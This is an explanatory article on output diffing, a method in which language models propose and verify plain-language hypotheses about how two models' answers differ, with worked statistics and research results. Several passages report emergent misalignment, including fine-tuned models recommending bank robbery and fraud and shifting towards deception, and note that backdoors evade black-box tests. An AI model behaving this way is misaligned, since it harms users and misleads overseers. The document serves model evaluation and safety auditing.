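# Using a language model to describe how two models' outputs differ

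## Comparing two language models by reading their answers

Output diffing identifies how two language models differ by comparing the texts they write, without examining their internals. A third language model reads answers from both and writes short plain-language statements of how they differ. A separate check then tests each statement on answers that were not used to write it. Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues introduced the first form of the method in 2022, for comparing any two collections of text. Most work applying it to a model before and after a change dates from 2025 and 2026.

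### Models, prompts and sampling

A language model is a program that continues text. Its input is a prompt, such as a user's question, and it builds the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. With $z_i$ as the score of token $i$ and $T$ as a setting known as the temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

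$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. This random drawing is called sampling. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 67, 24 and 9 percent. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 87 percent, and at a temperature near zero the software draws it almost every time.

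The same model can therefore give different answers to the same prompt. Lowering the temperature reduces this variation but doesn't quite remove it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, attribute the rest to the servers. The scores shift slightly depending on which other requests the machine is processing, and successive requests may go to different hardware. Comparing one answer from each of two models shows very little, since either model's second answer might differ just as much from its first. Comparing the models means comparing their distributions of answers, which requires many answers from each.

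Developers continue to change a model after its first training, most commonly by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its scores. To see what fine-tuning changed, testers need to compare the new version with a reference model, usually the version from just before the fine-tuning. Without a reference model, a tester who gets a nasty answer from the new version cannot tell whether fine-tuning caused it or the old version would have given it too.

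### What fixed tests miss

The usual way to check a changed model is to run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Benchmark scores are easy to compare, but *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks detect only what they were built to detect. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) adds that many tests of a model's character reduce its answer to a single token, "Yes" or "No". Two models can give the same token but differ in how they hedge, justify or elaborate.

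Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of a change that nobody thought to test for. A developer fine-tunes a model on bad examples from one narrow field, and the model starts to behave badly in unrelated fields. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) credit the discovery to Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers with deliberate security holes and then got malicious replies to questions unrelated to code.

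Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and then write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned each copy of GPT-4o on one kind of answer from one field, then asked the copies 44 open-ended questions. When asked for quick ways to get money, a copy trained on wrong car-maintenance advice listed "Rob a bank" first, followed by a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, which were often cartoonish. A person skimming the training data would presumably also be more likely to miss the subtle ones.

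A developer checking a car-advice model would ask it about brakes and oil changes, and perhaps run general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Neither check would have raised much alarm. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 13 datasets and compared each result with its reference model on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination. Four of the models misbehaved clearly more after fine-tuning, but their average score on three capability benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

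Even a test written for emergent misalignment can miss harmful changes in behaviour. Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment with a short list of questions from the original study, and Domingues and colleagues ran the eight-question version alongside their own broader test. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on the short list. On the broader test, the same fine-tuning raised discrimination by 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no change from the reference model and 1 means the worst possible rate. Fine-tuning on bad mathematics answers also produced a score of 0.00 on the short list, but it shifted deception by 0.31 on the broader test. The short list tracked the overall amount of misbehaviour fairly well but was much weaker at showing which behaviours had changed.

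Researchers disagree about how strong and how general emergent misalignment is. The two most recently released models in that comparison hardly showed it, with average shifts of 0.079 and 0.001 against 0.565 for the most susceptible model, though Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method barely reached the relevant parts of the second. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Qwen2.5, a 14-billion-parameter model, on risky financial advice, and then tried to undo it. Forty examples of sound advice seemed to cure the model, and a second round of bad advice did not bring the misbehaviour back. They then noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again, so the length of the training answers had affected the earlier result.

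### The method on an invented case

Suppose a company runs an assistant, version A, and fine-tunes it on a few thousand conversations from its support desk to get version B. The company meant to teach B its new product names and wants to know what else B learned. Version A is the reference model.

First the company collects a prompt set, 1,000 prompts from ordinary use, such as questions about a forgotten password, a covering letter, a lease or a recipe. Each version answers each prompt once, which gives 1,000 pairs of answers. Both versions get the same prompts because otherwise a difference between the answers might only reflect a difference between the questions. The pairs can only show differences that the prompts bring out, so if no prompt touches on medicine, they won't show a change in B's medical advice. This example borrows its numbers from Kempf and colleagues, who took their 1,000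 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, because it covers many topics without aiming at any particular difference.

A third language model, the proposer, then reads the pairs and writes hypotheses, each describing in natural language one way the two sets of answers differ. Suppose it writes two hypotheses, "version B gives shorter answers" and "version B is friendlier".

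The company should not believe either of them yet. Answers vary from one draw to the next, and anyone who reads enough pairs will find patterns that are due to chance. The proposer may also have written something that merely sounds likely. The company therefore needs to test both on held-out data, which means prompts and answers that the proposer never saw and that are used only for testing. It collects 500 new pairs of answers, one for each of 500 new prompts. The prompts must be new because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so an accidental pattern in the old answers could also appear in new answers to the old prompts. Pope and colleagues divide their data by prompt for this reason.

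Another language model, the verifier, now takes one hypothesis and one new pair at a time. It sees the prompt and the two answers in random order, without being told which version wrote which, and picks the answer that better fits "gives shorter answers", or neither. Suppose it picks B's answer in 380 pairs, A's in 70, and neither in 50. If the two versions were equally brief, each of the 450 decided pairs would be equally likely to go either way, so B's expected count would be 225, with a standard deviation of about 10.6. B's actual count is more than fourteen standard deviations higher. For "is friendlier", the verifier picks B in 160 pairs, A in 150, and neither in 190. Two equally friendly versions would often produce a gap that small, so the company drops the hypothesis.

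A word count is enough to check a difference in length, but friendliness or a tendency to excuse dishonesty can't be counted, so the verifier has to be a language model, which can make mistakes. A benchmark's designers decide in advance what to measure. Here, the company chose the prompts, but the proposer read the answers and then proposed length as something to measure.

### Answers, token probabilities, weights

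The company in the example owns both versions and could have examined them in any way it liked, but most outsiders reach a model through an API, an interface over which their software sends prompts to the provider's servers and receives answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels. Black-box access, which is all that output diffing needs, lets a tester send prompts and read answers, sometimes together with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the computation, such as the probabilities behind each token, and lets the tester fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access lets the tester see all of the model's internal activity.

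Token probabilities are good for detecting whether a model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and recorded the probabilities that came with it. On small open models, they could detect changes as slight as one step of fine-tuning by comparing averages over repeated requests. Running this test every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use the models' answers. However, only 23 percent of the model endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, returned probabilities.

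A second method does nearly as well using only the models' answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts on which two tokens tie for first place. At a temperature near zero, the model picks between the two at random, but even a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, so that one token wins every time. Such methods are useful because providers may alter a model without notice or break it by accident. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the answers to as many as 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. But these methods can't distinguish a repaired bug from a model that has begun to recommend crimes, so someone still has to find out what changed, which is the purpose of output diffing.

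A researcher who has both models' weights can compare their internal activity. Wang and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into features that can be named separately. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) offers a related technique as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns" in new models.

Outside testers rarely get that much access. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks; two organisations that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that the developer also decides what access they get. If a method needs only the models' answers, an evaluator, a university group or a business customer can use it without asking for special access.

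Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, hold that auditors should have at least black-box access. They argue that a system's answers are clearly evidence about that system, while the implications of its code or training data are easier to dispute. The same test also works on any model, however it is built, and doesn't expose trade secrets. They concede that answers cannot show what the developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice. Charnock and colleagues are more sceptical, because prompting cannot cover everything users might type and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that stay hidden until a particular input triggers them.

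Output diffing also requires answers from two models. Once a provider has withdrawn the old version, an outsider who did not save its answers can no longer compare it with the new one.

Output diffing is attractive for finding changes that no one had in mind, but how well it finds them is hard to measure. Researchers often turn to model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. If a developer has trained a model to give reckless financial advice, one can check whether recklessness appears among the hypotheses. But this tests only for a behaviour that someone already had in mind. With an ordinary fine-tuned model, there is no full list of the real differences to check against. One can therefore grade the hypotheses that a method produced but not the differences that it missed, a limit that Kempf and colleagues acknowledge in their own measures.

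## What counts as a description of a difference

Testers can grade a hypothesis only if they know what would make it true. "Version B is friendlier" could mean that B's answers are friendly and A's are not, that both are friendly but B's are more so, or that B is friendly to a wider range of people. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) gave a definition that much of the later work builds on.

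### A rule for comparing two texts

The definition applies to any two sources of text, $D_0$ and $D_1$, such as two newspapers or two models. A hypothesis is a phrase $s$, for instance "is longer in sentence length", together with a rule that compares a text $x_1$ from $D_1$ with a text $x_0$ from $D_0$:

$$h_s(x_1, x_0) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if people consider } x_1 \text{ more } s \text{ than } x_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

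"People" means a majority of several crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. The quality of a hypothesis is its classification accuracy,

$$CA(h_s) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim D_0,\; x_1 \sim D_1}\,[\,h_s(x_1, x_0)\,],$$

the probability that the rule picks out the text from $D_1$ when one text comes at random from each source. Crowdworkers are expensive, so a verifier model stands in for them. It judges every pair twice, once in each order, and a pair on which the two verdicts cancel out counts as half. A phrase that has nothing to do with the difference then scores about 0.5. In the support-desk example, "gives shorter answers" fitted version B's answer in 380 of 500 pairs and neither answer in 50, which makes (380 + 25)/500 = 0.81. "Is friendlier" gets (160 + 95)/500 = 0.51.

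The proposer was OpenAI's GPT-3, which could process only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so each prompt included five texts from each source. Five random texts may not show a difference if the sources overlap a lot. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict which source a text came from, and took many of their samples from the texts on which it was most confident. They collected 60 hypotheses, used the verifier to score each on 400 random pairs, and kept the five with the highest scores.

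"Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language" tests its system on 54 datasets that other researchers had sorted into two classes, each with a written description of how the classes differed. The authors rated how close the best of the system's five hypotheses came to that description, without knowing which variant of the system had produced it. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 with no verifier or extra training came close on 7 percent of the datasets. Adding a verifier to rank its hypotheses raised this to 31 percent, and also giving the proposer extra training raised it to 61 percent. A 175-billion-parameter proposer, also with a verifier and extra training, reached 76 percent.

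For texts about people who need shelter, the system wrongly proposed the description "is about earthquake", which is true of many of the same texts but means something else. Classification accuracy can't rule out this kind of error, because a description that is only correlated with the real difference also sorts the texts well.

In other cases the system did better than the people who had labelled the data. Several research groups had used one of the datasets, SUBJ, to test whether a model can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries of films. The authors checked the paper that introduced SUBJ and found that the sentences had come from a review site and a film database. In a spam dataset, the system found that spam contained more hyperlinks. The authors then tested a classifier trained on that dataset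 on ten of their own work messages that contained links. It marked all ten as spam, but none after the links were removed.

### One text, two texts, many texts

A year later, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, changed the definition. A hypothesis became a predicate, a statement that is true or false of a single text, such as "gives no sources". They write $T(h,x)$ for the certainty, from 0 to 1, that hypothesis $h$ is true of text $x$, and estimate it by averaging the answers of three crowdworkers. The validity of a hypothesis about $D_1$ is then

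$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_1}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_0}[T(h,x)].$$

If 60 of 100 answers from version B give no sources, and 35 of 100 from version A, the validity (V) is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. The older measure, classification accuracy (CA), compares one answer drawn at random from each version. The probability that only B's answer lacks sources is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39. The probability that the two answers are alike is 0.47, and these ties count as half, so the classification accuracy is 0.39 + 0.47/2 = 0.625. For any yes-or-no property, $CA = (1 + V)/2$, so the two measures rank such hypotheses identically.

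Validity and classification accuracy can differ for comparative claims, such as "is more cautious than". If every answer from both versions contains a warning, but B's warning is sterner in 80 percent of pairs, the predicate "is cautious" is true of every answer and has a validity of 0, while the comparative has a classification accuracy of 0.8. The 2023 system had GPT-3 rewrite comparatives into predicates, turning "sounds happier than those from Group B" into "sounds happy". This was sensible for claims like "is more likely to include slang", which can't be checked against a single text, because "includes slang" keeps all that matters. But fine-tuning can change the degree of something that both versions do, and the rewriting loses that kind of difference. A verifier that sees two answers side by side can still detect it.

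Claims about a whole collection, such as "B's answers are more varied", are harder to check because no single text, or pair with one text from each model, can confirm them. It also isn't settled what "more varied" means. *Beyond One Output* (2026) found that people who worked with model outputs often talked about diversity but had no shared way of measuring it. One participant asked whether stories with different plots should count as similar if they were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

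A predicate can sometimes capture part of such a claim. If version A picks its dogs' names evenly from 50 names and version B picks evenly from only five of those, then "calls the dog Fido" might be true of 20 percent of B's stories and 2 percent of A's. That difference is real, but it is only a symptom of B's narrower range of names. Measuring variety directly means comparing texts from the same model with each other, which neither formula above does. Two of B's stories will share a dog's name one time in five, compared with one time in fifty for A's.

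In 2022, GPT-3 tended to produce claims about collections unprompted, typically completions such as "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". The team blocked the word "group" and cut each hypothesis off at the first comma or full stop. The 2023 rewriting also missed some cases. When the system compared reviews of American Airlines with reviews of Delta, it proposed "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Only a review of American can satisfy that description, no matter how rude Delta's staff are.

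### Why both models get the same prompts

Most of the comparisons in the two papers are between datasets, where a difference in topic is a valid finding. The 2022 system reported that texts in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, describe pictures, which is correct because SNLI comes from image captions. When the comparison is between two models, a difference in topic usually just means they were asked different questions, and mistaking it for a difference between the models can be a large error.

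Suppose a company compares two versions of a model that behave identically, using saved conversations instead of new answers to shared prompts. Both versions mention contracts in 90 percent of their answers to legal questions and in 2 percent of their other answers. Legal questions make up 20 percent of the conversations saved from version A and 60 percent of those saved from version B, perhaps because some law firms signed up in between. Version A then mentions contracts in 19.6 percent of its answers and version B in 54.8 percent. The hypothesis "mentions contracts" therefore has a validity of 0.35 even though the models don't differ.

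Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, give a political example of the same error. Although national parks are not an especially partisan issue, talk of them helps predict which American party a speaker belongs to, mainly because public land is unevenly spread across the states.

Shared prompts remove the problem. With $p$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer, the validity becomes an average over prompts of the difference between the two models' answers to the same prompt:

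$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim B(p)}T(h,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim A(p)}T(h,y)\,\big]$$

If the models are identical, the difference is zero for every prompt, whatever the mix of topics. Pope and colleagues use shared prompts for this reason. The same logic applies in a randomised trial, the setting of *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025). When chance alone decides who gets a treatment, a systematic difference between the two groups' texts is an effect of the treatment. With shared prompts, only the model and the randomness of sampling vary. A difference of topic can still appear, for instance if B keeps steering questions about recipes towards diet pills, but then the model causes it.

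Averaging over prompts can also hide differences. If B gives shorter answers than A to programming questions and longer ones to medical questions, the two changes may cancel out. Xu and colleagues built an artificial test of this from summaries of US Congress bills. They arranged two collections so that the subjects more common in one before 2011 were more common in the other afterwards. Only a method that let the direction of a pattern depend on the period found the differences. Pope and colleagues lower the risk by grouping prompts by subject and asking for a separate hypothesis for each group.

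### Detecting a difference without describing it

Like the token-probability tests in the previous section, some methods that use only a model's texts can detect a change but not describe it. *You've Changed* (2025) computes features of the texts a model writes and compares their distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between two cumulative distributions. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025) compares the average entropy of two collections, roughly how unpredictable their wording is. Both depend on features that someone chose beforehand. An entropy test could not distinguish two models with the same average entropy, even if only one of them recommended crimes.

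Modarressi and colleagues avoid choosing features by giving a language model some texts labelled by group and having it guess the labels of others. If the guesses beat a trivial baseline, the groups may differ. To see whether luck could explain the margin, they shuffle the true labels many times and count how often the same guesses do at least as well against the shuffled labels. If this happens in $k$ of $B$ shuffles, the p-value is $(1+k)/(1+B)$, so 4 of 999 shuffles gives 0.005. The test is valid however the model arrived at its guesses, provided it never saw the hidden labels. Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't show what the difference is.

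Such a test can still help to judge a description. Modarressi and colleagues also measure a description's completeness, which is how well its themes alone predict the group compared with an unrestricted predictor that has the full texts. Completeness is close to 1 when the themes express most of the difference that the predictor can find, and close to 0 when the description misses something important. In their trial on abstracts of academic papers, a few simple themes captured almost all of this difference.

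Completeness estimates how much a report leaves out, even when no full list of the real differences exists. But it would be a poor guide to rare behaviour. If B ends every answer with an emoji, the predictor can be right every time from that alone, so "ends with an emoji" is a complete description by this measure. If B also gave dangerous medical advice in one answer out of 200, leaving that out of the report wouldn't change the score.

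A description can also pass a statistical test and still be wrong. Modarressi and colleagues imagine a language model that scores texts on the theme "talks about cars" but counts any vehicle. The groups' scores may really differ even though the texts are about boats. They therefore want a person who doesn't know which group each text came from to score the held-out texts.

### Adding a purpose

Two large collections of text differ in countless ways, and a valid difference may still be dull. The 2023 system therefore also takes a sentence or two about what the user wants to know, such as "comparing the side effects of drug A and drug B". Zhong and colleagues judge a hypothesis on its validity and its relevance to that purpose. Raters score relevance as 2, 1 or 0. If the purpose is to learn how the style of high-scoring essays differs from that of low-scoring ones, "write in first person" scores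 2 and "use the word 'I'" scores 1. "Argue for abortion" scores 0, and so would "achieves higher scores", even though it has the highest possible validity.

To test whether a system uses the stated purpose, they built SynD5, a set of 300 artificial problems with known solutions. In each problem the two collections differ in two ways. For example, one might be all English and the other all French, while only 60 to 100 percent of the texts differ in topic, such as sport against art. If the purpose is to compare topics, the language difference is a distraction, even though it has the higher validity. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the proposer, the system's answer matched the intended difference in 27 percent of the problems. This fell to 15 percent without the stated purpose, 8 percent without the model that checks validity, and 5 percent without either. Even the best figure is low, but the scoring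 was strict, and counting similar answers raises it to 53 percent.

The second collection, OpenD5, holds 675 real problems and 4.4 million texts, ranging from airline reviews to doctors' notes. Some of the problems compare the output of two language models. Three of the authors rated the relevance of 400 hypotheses without knowing whether the proposer had been given the purpose of the comparison. They gave the top score to 79 percent of the hypotheses written with the purpose and 52 percent of those written without it. They agreed only moderately with one another, and the gap was much smaller in crowdworkers' ratings.

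The system produced 3,296 findings on OpenD5, too many to check with paid raters. For about $1,500, crowdworkers checked 21 that had been picked by hand because they looked useful and likely to hold up. Thirteen passed, under a rule that keeps the expected share of false findings below one in ten. For example, reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of the parent airline, with a validity of 0.16. Because the 21 were picked by hand, the pass rate is weak evidence about the other findings.

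For all thirteen, the language model that checked validity gave a higher figure than the crowdworkers did, often more than twice as high (0.38 for legroom). Part of the gap may come from the model's misjudgements. But its figures also came from the same half of the data that the proposer used, which would inflate them even if the model judged correctly.

A purpose narrow enough to screen out the difference between English and French can also screen out an important change that nobody predicted. If the developers of the car-advice model from the previous section had asked only about differences in mechanical advice, "recommends crimes" would have scored 0 for relevance. A broader purpose, such as "changes that a customer might complain about", is probably safer, though it lets more dull findings through.

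### Three hard cases

Suppose a proposer writes that version B "gives shorter answers, cites fewer sources and sounds less certain", and that only the claim about length is true. A verifier that required all three properties would reject many short answers and make a real difference look weak, while one that accepted any short answer would let two false claims into the report along with the true one.

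*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains a real example. The paper used the 2023 method to find out which sentences of a Harry Potter chapter made people's brain activity hard to predict from a language model's internal activity. One hypothesis was that such sentences are emotionally charged, "making it challenging for language models" to interpret their tone. Its validity was 0.213, about the same as the 0.238 for the plainer hypothesis that they "include emotional language or descriptions". Reading the sentences can confirm that they are emotional, but it can't test the claim about why language models fail. Cutting hypotheses off at the first comma, as in 2022, prevents most such bundles, but it also rules out differences that take two clauses to state.

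"Gives better answers" also fails, but because it is too vague. It meets the comparative definition, since people can say which of two answers is better, and it may well be true. The 2023 instructions for crowdworkers use a similar phrase, "is better than group B", as their example of a property that nobody can judge on a single text. Even when "gives better answers" is true, it adds little to detecting a difference, because it doesn't specify whether the answers have become more accurate, more polite or just longer. Zhong and colleagues also rated how useful a finding would be to the person asking. For a seller reading bad reviews, an accusation that the company sells a bad product scored 0, and "says the wrench is missing" scored 2.

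The third case is an answer that reads "Yes, you should do it". The text is harmless on its own, but whether it is good advice depends on the question. Imagine 1,000 prompts, half of them sensible ("Should I see a doctor about this chest pain?") and half reckless ("Should I stop taking insulin now that I feel fine?"). Version A replies "Yes, you should do it" to the sensible ones and "No, don't" to the reckless ones, and version B does the reverse. Each version writes 500 copies of each reply, so every hypothesis about the answers alone has a validity of 0, and no classifier could tell the two sets of answers apart. If each text includes the prompt as well as the answer, "encourages a reckless plan" is true of 500 of B's 1,000 texts and none of A's, which gives it a validity of 0.5. Pairing the answers doesn't help unless the verifier is also given the prompt. Without the prompt, it would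 find a yes next to a no in all 1,000 pairs, with B's answer being the yes in half of them. The verifier that Pope and colleagues use is given both the prompt and the answer.

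## How a language model proposes candidate differences

Newer proposers can take in hundreds of answers, while GPT-3 in 2022 could take in about five texts from each source. Designers therefore have to decide how many answers the proposer should read at once and how to merge what it writes about different answers into a single list. These decisions affect which differences are listed.

### Batches of five pairs, then the failures

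*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) is a system for identifying what people mean when they say a model's answers have a certain feel, or "vibe". Each hypothesis is an axis with a description of each end, such as a tone axis that runs from formal to friendly. An axis is useful if one model's answers usually rank higher on it than the other model's.

Each round starts with 20 prompts and both models' answers to them. The proposer, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads them in four batches of five and lists the axes on which the answers differ, usually five to ten per batch. The lists overlap, since one batch might yield "emotional tone" and another "empathy". Software groups axes with similar wording, and GPT-4o removes duplicates until about ten remain. GPT-4o is also instructed to avoid axes that combine several ideas or are too vague to apply, such as "content quality".

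Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, serve as verifiers. As in the 2022 system, each judges every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The system combines the verdicts into a score $v$, which is 1 if model A's answer is higher on the axis, −1 if model B's is, and 0 for a tie. The separability of an axis is its average score over $n$ pairs:

$$\text{sep} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

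With the counts from the support-desk example, the separability of "gives shorter answers" is (70 − 380)/500 = −0.62, and the minus sign means that B is higher on the axis. For friendliness it is (150 − 160)/500 = −0.02. VibeCheck discards axes whose separability has an absolute value below 0.05, so it would discard friendliness.

VibeCheck also discards axes on which the two verifiers disagree too much, meaning that their Cohen's kappa is below 0.2, a lenient threshold. Kappa is $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is how often they agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 70 percent of pairs and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.4.

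A logistic regression gives each surviving axis a weight and predicts from the scores which model wrote which answer. When the prediction is wrong, the two answers probably differ in some way that the list doesn't cover. In the next round, GPT-4o gets those pairs in batches of five, along with the existing axes, and has to find differences that the axes don't capture. Dunlap and colleagues usually ran three rounds, and found that new axes stopped helping much after three to five rounds.

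The main test used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. Llama-3-70B was about as popular there as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although both beat it on standard benchmarks. On 839 held-out comparisons, the ten best axes were enough to identify which model wrote which answer 80 percent of the time, up from 69 percent after one round. Ten generic axes, which GPT-4o listed without seeing any answers, reached 72 percent. One round of reading 20 pairs therefore did worse than the generic list, and the advantage came from later rounds, which returned to the pairs the earlier axes had failed on.

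The axes described Llama as friendlier and funnier, with more examples, more bold and italic text and fewer comments on ethics. Voters tended to like all of these traits. A second regression used the axes to predict the votes and was right about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but the generic list did just as well.

Dunlap and colleagues also compared models on mathematics, news summaries and image captions, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet standing in for human voters. The axes predicted the voters' choices better than always guessing the more popular model only for captions, where they were right 89 percent of the time and the guess 80 percent. For summaries, the axes were right 61 percent of the time and the guess 71 percent. On mathematics problems that both models had solved, the axes were right 73 percent of the time, while always guessing GPT-4o over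 Llama-3-405B was right 76 percent of the time. The axes identified the models more accurately than they predicted preferences, with 97 percent for mathematics, 71 percent for summaries and 99 percent for captions.

In an earlier study, 200 annotators compared answers by people with answers by GPT-3.5 and described the differences. VibeCheck found most of the same differences in answers from the same collection, though three of its ten axes were versions of one observation, that GPT-3.5 writes longer and more detailed answers. It missed two differences: GPT-3.5 sometimes makes up facts, and it sticks closely to the question where people stray from it. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the misses to the model that proposed the differences, because it was a GPT model and both missed differences concern weaknesses of GPT models.

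Even when the proposer suggests accuracy as an axis, the verifier may not be able to judge it. One question asked which way the parabola $x = ay^2$ opens if $a$ is negative. Llama answered "down", and GPT-4 correctly answered "left". GPT-4o-mini rated Llama's answer as more accurate.

### One pair at a time

VibeCheck's proposer reads only 20 pairs in a round, so it will probably miss a difference that shows up in one answer out of fifty. Kempf and colleagues had their proposer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 1,000 pairs from the WildChat prompts, one pair per call. The example below follows one of their model organisms, Qwen-2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, through the four steps of their process. As a side effect, the fine-tuning shortened the model's answers from an average of 496 tokens to 68. The counts in the middle of the example are invented, but the final hypothesis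 and its test results are real.

In the first step, Gemini receives a prompt and both models' answers, and lists how the answers differ, naming the model that shows each property more strongly. Many of these lists would include something like "Model B is more concise". They would also include differences specific to one pair of answers, such as "Model A gives an oven temperature".

The second step groups similar remarks. Software first replaces the model names with a neutral placeholder and stores the originals. Otherwise, "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" might end up in different clusters because of the names. An embedding model then turns each remark into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. Software shortens each list to 30 numbers, and a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for clusters of many remarks with similar lists. HDBSCAN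 can leave stray remarks out of every cluster, and would probably do so with the remark about oven temperature.

Next, Gemini reads the remarks in each cluster and writes a single hypothesis specific enough to test, such as "Provides short and concise answers".

The last step uses the stored names to decide which model the hypothesis describes. If 570 of the cluster's 600 remarks (95 percent) were originally about the fine-tuned model, the hypothesis becomes a claim about that model. The software drops any cluster in which the leading model accounts for less than 65 percent of the remarks, such as a cluster about humour that split 55 to 45.

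A verifier then checks each hypothesis against the 1,000 pairs it came from, rejects any that get the direction of the difference wrong, and tests the rest on 500 held-out pairs. The hypothesis about shorter answers applied to 82.6 percent of the held-out pairs, and in 94.2 percent of those the fine-tuned model gave the shorter answer.

Masking the names could cause a problem. "The fine-tuned model is more concise" and "the reference model is more verbose" describe the same difference, but they name different models. An embedding model may well place them close together, since both are about length. If a cluster held 600 remarks of the first kind and 400 of the second, only 60 percent would name the fine-tuned model, and the software would drop a difference that every remark supported. This evidently didn't happen in the Qwen experiment.

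The 65 percent rule is much stricter for large clusters than for small ones. If two models were identical and each remark were equally likely to name either, a cluster of 100 remarks would pass by chance about 0.4 percent of the time, and a cluster of 20 about 26 percent of the time. A small cluster can therefore easily produce a false hypothesis, which the later checks have to catch.

### Twenty answers from each model on one topic

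Pope and colleagues sort prompts from three collections into groups before the proposer receives any input. Persona contains statements in 135 categories, such as agreeableness or interest in science, and the model is asked whether it would say them. Each category is a group. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and BOLD contains 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia. For these two, they use an embedding model to measure how similar the prompts are, then the k-means algorithm to divide them into a preset number of groups, 15 for TruthfulQA and 50 for BOLD.

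For each group, the proposer reads 20 answers from each model, listed as two blocks, and writes one hypothesis of at most 100 words. The proposer is the August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5, with reasoning effort set to high. It is instructed to look for differences in content more than in style.

If every group got the same instructions, GPT-5 would tend to report the most obvious difference repeatedly. Pope and colleagues therefore add a list of themes to avoid to the prompts and update it during the run. After the first ten hypotheses, and again after every ten that pass a provisional test, the software sorts the hypotheses so far into up to five clusters and picks the most central one from each. GPT-5 summarises what these have in common, and the summary becomes the list in the next prompts.

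They tested the instruction by running the method with and without it on the Persona prompts. When they compared a Llama model with a copy trained on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, 117 of 135 hypotheses passed the held-out test with the instruction, and 124 passed without it. When they compared a Llama model with a copy in which they had edited ten facts, 9 hypotheses passed with the instruction and 18 passed without it.

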